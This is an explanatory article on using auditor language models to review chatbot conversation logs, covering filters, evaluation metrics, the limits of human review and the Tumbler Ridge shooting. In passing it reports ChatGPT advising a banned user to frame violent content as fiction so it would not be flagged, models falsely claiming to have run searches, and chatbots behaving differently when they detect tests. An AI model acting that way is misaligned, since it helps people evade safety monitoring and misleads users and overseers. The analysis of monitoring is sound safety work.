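# Using auditor language models to review millions of chatbot conversations

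## What does it mean for a language model to audit chatbot conversations?

Companies that run chatbots usually store users' conversations with them. An auditor model is a language model that reads these logs afterwards and labels them. The labels record, for example, whether the chatbot followed the company's rules or whether what it told the user was true. The auditor model never talks to the user. A conversation's annotation consists of the auditor model's labels and any scores and reasons it writes down. A company can use annotations to count how often something goes wrong or to pick out the few conversations a person should read.

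In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They had GPT-5 check the last reply in a conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use.

### One conversation, three judgements

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website. A man who takes warfarin, a drug that thins the blood, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot replies that the two are safe together for a few days, and that he should check with a pharmacist. He thanks it and adds that he has already been taking both since Monday. When he also mentions that his gums now bleed when he brushes his teeth, the chatbot recommends a softer toothbrush.

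The pharmacy's system saves the four messages along with the date, the model version and the drug leaflet the chatbot looked up. A program removes the man's name and account number. That night the system sends the log to the auditor model with the pharmacy's written rules and a list of questions. The format can be simple. The sample prompts in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), a paper on customer-service calls, consist of a transcript, one question and the permitted answers. One question is whether the agent verified the caller's identity, and the model may answer only yes or no.

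When users ask about combining medicines, the company requires its pharmacy chatbot to refer them to a pharmacist and never suggest a dose. The chatbot followed both rules, so it passes on policy compliance.

The reply fails on factual fidelity. It is false, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and it contradicts its own source, the leaflet, which warns against the combination. These faults are separate, because if the leaflet had been out of date, the chatbot could have followed it faithfully and still been wrong.

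The man's second message mentions bleeding, which is a harm indicator. The auditor model cannot determine whether the drugs or ordinary gum disease caused it, but the mention is enough for the model to flag the conversation. A pharmacist reads the conversation the next morning.

A company that audited only for policy compliance would have counted this conversation as a success. The judgements also require different evidence. A model needs the transcript and the rules to check compliance, and some knowledge of pharmacology, or at least the drug's leaflet, to check the facts. It has to read the user's words rather than the chatbot's to notice the mention of gums.

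### Filters and simulated tests

Auditing of this kind differs from real-time filtering, which works during a conversation and can change what the user sees. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) covers both. During a conversation, classifiers (versions of the company's model Claude with special prompts or extra training) check for particular violations. When they detect one, the company can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Separately, Anthropic studies its traffic in bulk to learn how common particular harms are, partly with an insights tool, formerly called Clio, that groups conversations by topic.

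A filter has to decide within moments whether to let a reply through, based only on what the user and chatbot have written so far. In the pharmacy case, it might have caught the false claim about ibuprofen, but it could not have taken the bleeding gums into account when it let the first reply through, because the man had not mentioned them yet. The auditor model has more time and can use the whole conversation, but it runs too late to stop anything.

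In practice, the line between auditors and filters blurs. *Amazon One Medical Launches Health AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Amazon's Health AI, a medical assistant for the American public, has "auditor agents" that review conversations in real time. In the terms used here, those are closer to filters. But Andrew Diamond, chief medical officer of Amazon's clinic business One Medical, also told Fierce Healthcare (*Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*) that automated checks evaluate every interaction and pass only a fraction on to human clinicians. That is much like the invented pharmacy example at full scale. Diamond called the performance "extraordinary" but gave no error rates.

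Before launch, Amazon's clinicians had tested the assistant on synthetic conversations. This kind of testing is different from auditing logs, but it also uses the word "auditor", with a different meaning. Petri is an open-source set of tests that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has since applied to every new Claude model. In Petri, the "auditor" is a model that acts out scenarios with the chatbot under test, and a separate "judge" model scores the transcripts. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used Petri to have Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 30 types of vulnerable user. It held three conversations per type with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns each. *PROBE* (2026) also uses "auditor" this way, for a small model trained to play a customer and prompted to write only the customer's next message.

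In *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), an auditor probes a target model and a judge grades the result. The judge's work resembles auditing stored logs, except that no real user took part in the conversations it grades.

### What only real logs can show

Tests are a poor way to measure how often something happens. Developers choose test prompts because they are difficult or dangerous, so the failure rate in a test is not a good estimate of the failure rate in use. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute how many people had used chatbots to diagnose themselves and how often the answers were wrong. Nobody knew, and they pointed out that laboratory testing could not be used to find out.

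To forecast how a new model would behave after release, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the true rates, but one was far off. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate in the logs after release was 35.2. They could only discover the error from the real logs, and they attribute it mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service, which seems plausible.

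Chatbots may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues used a detector built on GPT-5.2 to classify whether transcripts came from evaluations. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Obvious cues such as exam-style questions explained much of this difference.

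Tests can be made more realistic, up to a point. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Petri's transcripts were judged more realistic than genuine ones in only 4.6 percent of comparisons. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8 percent. The rate at which the tested models cheated did not change significantly, so the lack of realism may not have distorted that result. Logs are useful even to people who prefer tests, because they supply a baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary traffic. The report adds that a model may know it is being tested even if it never mentions it.

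Scripted tests are also short, while some users come back to the same chatbot for weeks. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a model to label about 47,000 turns of conversation with companion chatbots and with GPT-4.1. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. The 110 people in that part of the work were volunteers in a controlled study, so this is not quite evidence of ordinary use, but a ten-turn simulation could hardly have detected the change.

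Reviewing logs has limits too. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Developers still need tests that deliberately search for such failures. Logs also don't record what users do after a conversation, so the pharmacy's records would not show whether the man saw a doctor.

### How to score an auditor model

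Suppose pharmacists carefully read 1,000 of the chatbot's conversations and find a dangerous false claim in 20 of them. Their verdicts are the reference labels. The auditor model then reads the same 1,000 conversations without seeing the verdicts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous false claim | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No such claim | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

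- Prevalence is the true share of conversations with the problem: 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent.
- Recall is the share of bad conversations that the model flagged: 16 of 20, or 80 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake: 49 of 980, or 5 percent.
- Precision is the share of flags that were deserved: 16 of 65, or about 25 percent.

So a model that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in twenty still produces three false flags for every correct one, because harmless conversations are so much more common. The ratio gets worse as the problem gets rarer. At the prevalence of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the same recall and false-positive rate would yield about 28 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones per 100,000 conversations.

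The opposite pattern also occurs. Chu and colleagues used one category for replies in which the chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user to outside help. The model was usually right when it applied this label (precision was 0.85 to 0.92), but it missed about two thirds of the cases (recall was 0.29 to 0.34). Chu and colleagues therefore treat their counts for this category as lower bounds.

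### Where the idea came from

Automated review of conversations was first developed for call centres. *Automated Quality Monitoring in the Call Center with ASR and Maximum Entropy* (Zweig, Siohan and colleagues, 2006) describes a system built at IBM that transcribed recorded calls, answered standard questions about them by matching patterns of words, and ranked them by quality. One such question was whether the agent used courteous phrases. Human monitors received the calls at both ends of the ranking. Apart from the language model, this system had most of the design now used to audit chatbot conversations. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that human reviewers in call centres still typically check less than 5 percent of calls, though call centres have begun to use language models to automate the checks.

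The practice of judging text against a written policy comes from content moderation on social platforms. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) describes a free service that gave software developers classifiers for sexual, hateful or violent text, among other categories. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a method in which experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, clarify the policy and repeat the process. They can then train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. Semafor reported at the time that the method did better than lightly trained moderators but not experienced ones.

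Researchers have used language models to grade other models' answers. Gautam and colleagues point out that these graders have known biases, since the order of the answers affects their grades and they favour long answers and their own. An auditor model is also a grader, and there is no reason to expect it to be free of these biases.

Narayanan and Kapoor made an early explicit case for applying these methods to chatbot logs. They wanted AI companies to publish regular reports on harmful output, and argued that a small sample of conversations would be enough and that software could do much of the work. For example, a model could pick out conversations about medicine, and an expert would then decide whether the advice was wrong. They did not think the process could be fully automatic, because a company with a perfect detector could build it into the chatbot and prevent the harm. They may be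 right about that, but their argument seems weaker for auditing after the fact, when the detector has more time and can use the whole conversation.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took the transcript of a user named Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, and ran it through classifiers that OpenAI had released and helped develop. The classifiers flagged more than 85 percent of the chatbot's messages, Futurism reported. Fortune (2025) quoted Adler's complaint that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety work.

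The most confident advocate is probably Dave Willner, whom OpenAI thanked in its 2023 announcement. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) argues that the hard part of moderation was getting a machine to apply a policy, not handling the volume. Older classifiers learned from labelled examples what hate speech, for instance, tends to look like, and did not take the policy itself as input. Whenever the policy changed, people had to relabel the data and engineers had to retrain the model, which took weeks or months. A language model can take the policy as part of its input, so a company can change what the model catches by editing the policy.

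Willner's example is CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters that his company, Zentropi, trained to follow whatever policy it is given instead of relying on a built-in idea of what is harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also take a written policy as input. Willner reports that CoPE labels content as accurately as the far larger GPT-4o and answers in under 200 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card. He used Zentropi's tools to make a labeller for requests to undress real people in photographs in about an hour. He had not tested the labeller on a second dataset, where he expected it to do somewhat worse. He concedes that vague standards ("this feels creepy") may not suit the method, and that performance across languages is still hard to test.

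Willner sells this technology, which is a reason for some skepticism, but the argument about policy seems sound. It applies fairly directly to chatbot logs, because a company's rules for its chatbot are also written down. It applies much less to checking factual accuracy, since a model wouldn't learn that ibuprofen and warfarin are a bad mix from reading a policy, however carefully.

No single paper founded the idea of training dedicated models to audit stored logs. The nearest thing to a worked-out proposal is *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026). In its scenario, a company writes a new rule and wants to know whether its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as sending email or booking travel) have already broken it. One model reads each stored record once, without knowing any rule, and writes a short factual account of what the agent did. Another model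 later checks each new rule against the account alone. On 900 records, this was at least as accurate as having the same model reread everything, and with eight rules to check on long records, it used about a fifth as much text. On rules that combined several facts, special training for the writing model helped little, and the best results came from a model without that training that wrote plain prose. The method did badly on rules about the content of messages, which makes up nearly all of a chatbot log.

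## Why can people not review the conversations themselves?

OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users. It had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app by August 2026, and Meta reported over a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Monthly counts run higher than weekly ones because they include people who use a service only once that month.

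In July 2025, ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. At the same rate per person, today's users would send more than four billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the service more often over time, so the real number is probably higher.

### The arithmetic

If a reviewer needs three minutes to read and label a conversation, one million conversations would take 50,000 hours, or 6,250 eight-hour working days. At that rate, the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed with GPT-5 would have taken one person about 35 years.

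Three minutes is a fairly brisk pace. In 2023, Time magazine reported on workers in Kenya who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama. The workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the target was 70, or about one every eight minutes.

Even if each of ChatGPT's weekly users had only one conversation a week, there would be about 170 million conversations a day, and reading them all would take more than a million full-time reviewers.

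Even if software chooses which conversations people read, there can still be too many to review. If it flags 1 percent of a million daily conversations, reviewers have 10,000 to read each day. That takes 500 hours, the work of about 63 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. But the auditor model in the pharmacy example flagged 6.5 percent. At that rate the company would need about 400 reviewers, and they would spend three quarters of their time on false alarms. For a service the size of ChatGPT, even a 1 percent flag rate would require more than 10,000 reviewers.

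### Who reads conversations now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools scan what users write and how they behave. When these tools flag a conversation or an account, trained staff assess it alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal bans.

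This suggests that a person looks at every flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated less than a week later, says only that the team "may review flagged content".

Neither document gives the size of the team. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted by Futurism, called the group that handles threats to other people "a small team". If it had 60 people who each spent three minutes on a conversation, they could read 9,600 a day, or about one in 18,000 of the 170 million. They could keep up only if OpenAI's tools flagged fewer than six conversations in 100,000. Calculator hacking alone, the minor fault that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4, occurred about six times as often.

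If flags arrive faster than people can read them, a backlog builds up. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice can wait two months for the answer, but a reviewer who opens a threat of violence after two months is probably too late. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) describes the logs of Phoenix Ikner, who faces murder charges over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 and has pleaded not guilty. On the morning of the attack, he asked ChatGPT eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings in just under three hours. The shooting began about three minutes after his last question, so a reviewer would have had about three hours at most to act on the messages before it started.

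OpenAI also has human reviewers who, along with its software, look for signs that a teenager is in acute distress. The company may then alert the parents. According to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that these alerts often came late or not at all when minors discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The software, the reviewers or both could be at fault.

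Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that OpenAI also has people read users' ChatGPT prompts to improve its models. The project employs hundreds of contractors, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. A contractor reads an excerpt from a real conversation, summarises what the user wanted and rates several possible replies from one to seven. The aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and reducing its use of emojis. If the team that handles threats is still small, OpenAI probably has more people reading conversations to improve ChatGPT than to find threats.

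One of these contractors, who lives in North America, earns more than $50 an hour, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. At $50 an hour, spending three minutes reading a conversation costs $2.50, and reading all of ChatGPT's conversations would cost over $400 million a day.

Reviewers also tend to find only what their employer tells them to look for. When some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company was not yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress, and did not see how common the disturbing conversations were. More investigators with the same instructions would probably have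 missed these conversations too.

### Tumbler Ridge

In the best-known case of human review at OpenAI, software flagged the problem, and the later dispute was mostly about what people did next.

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The case then went to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to contact the police.

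OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police. They believed the case did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026). OpenAI banned the account.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account and told ChatGPT about the ban. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) found that the chatbot explained why the system would flag such content and advised her to present it as fiction. She kept using that account to discuss violence for eight months.

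On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts 27 wounded. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. The company has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after her name became public.

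Sixteen days after the attack, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's new protocol in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The criteria for calling the police are more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a time. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June account today, it would refer the account to the police under the new protocol.

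She also wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the attack. She does not mention anyone rechecking old bans against the new criteria. A small team would struggle to do that, but an auditor model could do it overnight. Nagarajan and colleagues designed their method for a similar situation, in which a company has a new rule and a store of old records.

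So detection worked on the first account but failed on the second. Most of the anger has been about the first, because OpenAI had the warning and did not pass it to the police. Victims and their families have filed more than three dozen lawsuits, and British Columbia sued in September 2026, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. OpenAI denies the families' allegations, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. In November Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risk policy, told a British public inquiry that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning at the time, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

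The leaders' decision looks terrible in hindsight, but it is harder to judge by what was known in June 2025, since plenty of people write violent fiction. It is also unclear whether a call would have prevented the attack, because the local police already knew of other worrying behaviour. But the employees who wanted to call had only the information available then, and OpenAI has since adopted a rule in line with their view.

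OpenAI now refers users to the police far more often than it used to. The Wall Street Journal put its earlier rate at roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. The company made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, at least 25 times the old rate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not give a figure for any earlier quarter or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

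One of the two cases it cited as evidence that referrals help involves a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

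### What more staff would not fix

Even if a company could afford a million reviewers, they would still disagree with one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to review about ten cases and decide when to call the police. The investigators wanted to call them far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company has said that police can distress a young person and their family by arriving unannounced.

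Two of the cases the staff discussed involved teenagers and school shootings. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning one. It did not report a boy in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates for hours at a time and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. According to Mint, employees know of no violence by him since. The lack of known violence does not prove that the decision was right, just as one attack would not prove that OpenAI should report everyone who writes such things.

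Reviewers also often disagree in less dramatic work. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians judging ChatGPT's replies about mental health and emotional reliance agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people answering at random would agree half the time. The clinicians were judging replies in their own field, so reviewers with less training may well agree less often. A company can have three people read each conversation and take the majority view, but this triples the work, and it doesn't help much when they disagree about how to weigh privacy against safety.

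The work can also harm the people who do it. The passages that Sama's workers labelled described child sexual abuse, murder and suicide, among other things, and all four workers Time interviewed said the job had left mental scars. They took home less than $2 an hour. OpenAI wanted their labels to train a filter, so even the automated alternative began with people reading the worst material. Hiring more reviewers would reduce each person's exposure but expose more people. More accurate screening might not reduce exposure for the reviewers who remain, because a larger share of the conversations they read would contain real abuse and despair.

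A reviewer also needs the right language and expertise. In the Brazilian case, someone had to judge two months of messages, presumably in Portuguese. A worldwide service needs people who can do this in every language its users write, including those that produce only a few flags a week, and who know what counts as a joke or a threat in each. In the pharmacy example, a reviewer with no medical training would probably have approved the reply about ibuprofen, because it was polite and mentioned a pharmacist. OpenAI brings in experts for difficult cases, but a reviewer first has to notice that a case is difficult, which is most of the work when the problem is a false statement about a drug.

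The three-minute assumption does not hold for very long records. Ikner sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in a year, and with the replies they would fill about ten books. At 80,000 words per book and 250 words per minute, a reviewer would need more than 50 hours to read the whole record. The Mother Jones reporter read all of Ikner's prompts, which were mostly short, but the chatbot's replies made up the overwhelming majority of the text. Reading only the prompts is a sensible shortcut for judging the user, but a reviewer who wants to judge the chatbot has to read its replies.

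A company also can't safely read only the end of a user's record. OpenAI points out that a message that seems harmless alone can become worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations. Dividing the record among ten reviewers saves time, but then none of them sees the whole pattern.

Finally, every additional reviewer is another stranger reading private conversations. Project Lily's contractors do not see usernames, and software first removes names, addresses and phone numbers. But OpenAI concedes that the software can miss unusual identifying details. The contractors also receive a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which sometimes includes a location. Some users whose conversations they read had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange confidential.

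Protecting users' privacy makes it harder for human reviewers to judge conversations well. A reviewer deciding whether a threat is serious would like to know the user's age, where they live and what they wrote last month, but a privacy filter should remove these details, or a cautious company would withhold them. An auditor model needs context too, and storing conversations for it carries its own risks, but it means that no person has to read most of the conversations.

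### The work that remains for people

People still have to write the rules that a model applies. Once OpenAI's staff had settled on a threshold for calling the police, whether the investigators' or the lawyers', a model could have applied it to every conversation. Choosing between the two means deciding how many needless police visits are acceptable for each attack that might be prevented, and a model can't settle that by reading the logs. It could at least have counted the users each threshold would catch. Ten cases showed where the staff disagreed but were too few to show what either threshold would do across hundreds of millions of users.

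People also have to decide on individual referrals, at least for now. OpenAI says this is because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. That may become less true as models improve, and people did not capture Van Rootselaar's intent very well either. Accountability seems a stronger reason, because a referral can lead to 54 days in a cell, and the person held there ought to be able to find out who made the decision and challenge it. Companies don't yet make this easy. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so. In one of them, a user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

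People's other job is to supply reference labels. Without the pharmacists' verdicts on 1,000 conversations, nobody could have known that the auditor model missed four dangerous replies. Labeling takes far fewer readings than reviewing everything, though the number depends on how rare the problem is. The labelers have to read slowly and do the reading themselves. In September 2026, 404 Media, the outlet behind the Project Lily story, reported that contractors reviewing AI output for OpenAI projects had used AI tools for the work despite explicit bans. Some lost their jobs or their places on projects, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026). If a chatbot produces the reference labels, a company that tests its auditor model against them is only measuring how well two models agree.

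## How is an auditor model built, and what does it write down?

Building an auditor model starts with a set of written rules. The builders turn the rules into questions, collect conversations with known answers, and train a model or write instructions for one. They then test it on conversations it has not seen and revise whatever failed, often including the rules.

### Writing the questions

The pharmacy chatbot's reply passed on policy compliance because it told the man to check with a pharmacist, but nobody had defined what counted as a referral. If the auditor's question were "Does the reply tell the user to speak to a pharmacist before taking the medicines together?", the same reply would probably fail, because it also called the combination safe.

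OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing each policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and four to six short borderline examples. It also advises writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and tell the model to send ambiguous cases to a person. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) worked best, though the model could handle about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies into one prompt slightly reduced accuracy, which is a reason to split a long rulebook into separate questions.

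### Collecting labels

Builders then need conversations labeled with the right answers. Bad conversations are rare and slow to find by hand, so builders often use language models to write examples, label them, or both.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small safety model trained on 54.1 million samples. Most came from public datasets. For about 4.4 million, a language model rewrote harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. For instance, a passage about arson can be a "yes" example for a question about violence and a "no" example for a question about a neighbouring category. This teaches the safety model to tell rules apart instead of flagging anything unpleasant.

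Dave Willner's company used a cheaper method to label text for CoPE, its policy-reading model. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) calls the method binocular labelling. The team wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus reword it without changing the meaning. A moderation tool running on GPT-4 then labelled the same texts under both versions. People read only the texts whose two labels differed, chose the better label and clarified the policy. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. The auditor model in the pharmacy example, with precision of 25 percent and recall of 80 percent, has an F1 of only 0.38.

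Binocular labelling works well for finding vague wording but poorly for finding mistakes that GPT-4 makes under both wordings, because nobody reads those texts. Such mistakes are probably common. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of abuse-detection research, reports that biases in model-written labels run in the same direction across datasets and prompts. Collecting more labels from the same model doesn't average them out.

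Suppose the labelling model has wrongly learned that herbal remedies never interact with medicines. It will approve every reply that recommends St John's wort to someone on warfarin, and an auditor trained on its labels will learn to do the same. Test labels from the same model would not reveal the mistake. A pharmacist would have a reasonable chance of noticing it by reading a random sample of the labels, including those that both versions of the policy agreed on.

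Human labels contain mistakes too, and models can help correct them. In *Protect* (2025), a larger "teacher" model changed about 21 percent of the original labels in a safety dataset, mostly by clearing items wrongly marked as failures. Calvi and colleagues dropped samples when a language model disagreed with the dataset's label. This removes errors, but also cases that people got right and the model got wrong, which a new auditor most needs in its training data.

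### What the model writes down

The fullest output format in OpenAI's guide is a short structured record: whether the content breaks the policy, which rules it breaks, how confident the model is, and a sentence or two of explanation. An auditor of conversations needs a little more. For the pharmacy conversation, it might produce these two records:

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
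| Question | Does the user report a possible side effect? | Does the reply suggest a dose? |
| Label | Yes | Nothing to report |
| Severity | 3 of 4 | None |
| Quoted evidence | User, second message: "my gums bleed when I brush" | None |
| Reason | Bleeding gums can be a sign of too much blood thinning, and the user takes warfarin with ibuprofen. | The reply mentions "a few days" but no amount. |
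| Confidence | Medium | High |
| Flag | Yes | No |

The quotation is the easiest field to check, because a program can search the transcript for the exact words and reject the record if they are missing. But a genuine quotation may still prove nothing, because a model primed to find harm will usually pick out some phrase as evidence. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a precaution for making training data. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini on each text twice, once under the assumption that the text was safe and once under the assumption that it was unsafe. For unsafe texts, they kept only the incriminating words that it picked out both times.

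The auditor's stated reason helps a human reviewer, but it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its gpt-oss-safeguard models can contain made-up material, including rules that are not in the policy they were given.

An auditor model needs the option to answer "nothing to report", because a model required to name a fault will do so even when there is none. Even with that option, deciding whether there is a problem can be harder than grading its severity. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a language model graded the severity of harm in chatbot replies using Microsoft's published definitions. Of its 329 errors, 233 were harmless replies graded as harmful, 76 were harmful replies graded as harmless, and only 20 were harmful replies given the wrong severity. Most replies were harmless, which partly explains this pattern. Nearly half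 of the errors involved educational or explanatory text, and most of the rest came from alarming words.

Confidence is useful only if it matches accuracy, because companies use it to decide which records people read. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in publicly available safety models, and found that each model had a gap of more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. A model with that gap might be right 60 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. Pham and colleagues trained their own model with a heavier penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence, and its gap was 6 to 10 points.

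### Three designs

The simplest auditor is a general model with instructions. The company sends it the transcript and the policy. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 this way. The weakness is that, as Willner writes, even the strongest models tend to label content according to their own safety training.

Better instructions greatly improve accuracy. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted content into a detailed scheme of moderation categories with 67.6 percent accuracy. When the system looked up the relevant rules for each item and added them to the prompt, accuracy rose to 90.4 percent. The prompt can also use labelled examples instead of written rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that the best models did about equally well with either, but that examples cost 2.7 times as much as rules with Gemini 3.5 and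 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

A company can instead fine-tune a classifier for one fixed policy. During fine-tuning, a program has the model classify thousands of labelled texts, compares each answer with the label and adjusts the model's internal weights to make the right answer more likely. The finished classifier is fast and cheap to run, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), but gathering enough examples can be slow and costly.

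Meta's Llama Guard (2023) set the pattern for chatbots. It is a language model fine-tuned to sort prompts and replies using a list of harms. Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard followed, each with its own list. *CourtGuard* (2026) quotes part of the list for Llama Guard 4. The part it quotes covers violent crime, sexual exploitation of children and hateful content, among other things, but includes nothing like the pharmacy's rule about referrals. These models can be very small. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters performs about as well as guard models 23 to 90 times its size.

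Fixed classifiers also tend to fail outside the conditions they were built for. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10 percent of the misinformation requests written in Igbo, but often more than 30 percent of those in other languages. Changing the format can be just as bad. Pham and colleagues tested a small guard model, Qwen3Guard, that did well on ordinary prompts and replies but had an F1 of 4 percent on a benchmark with its own policies and records of AI agents at work. They rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and two kinds of agent log, and trained the model on all of them. Its F1 rose to 65 percent. A company auditing whole conversations should therefore train its model on them.

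The remaining design is a model trained to apply whatever policy it is given. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models for anyone to download, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which have roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, such as a full chat, then writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and gives a verdict.

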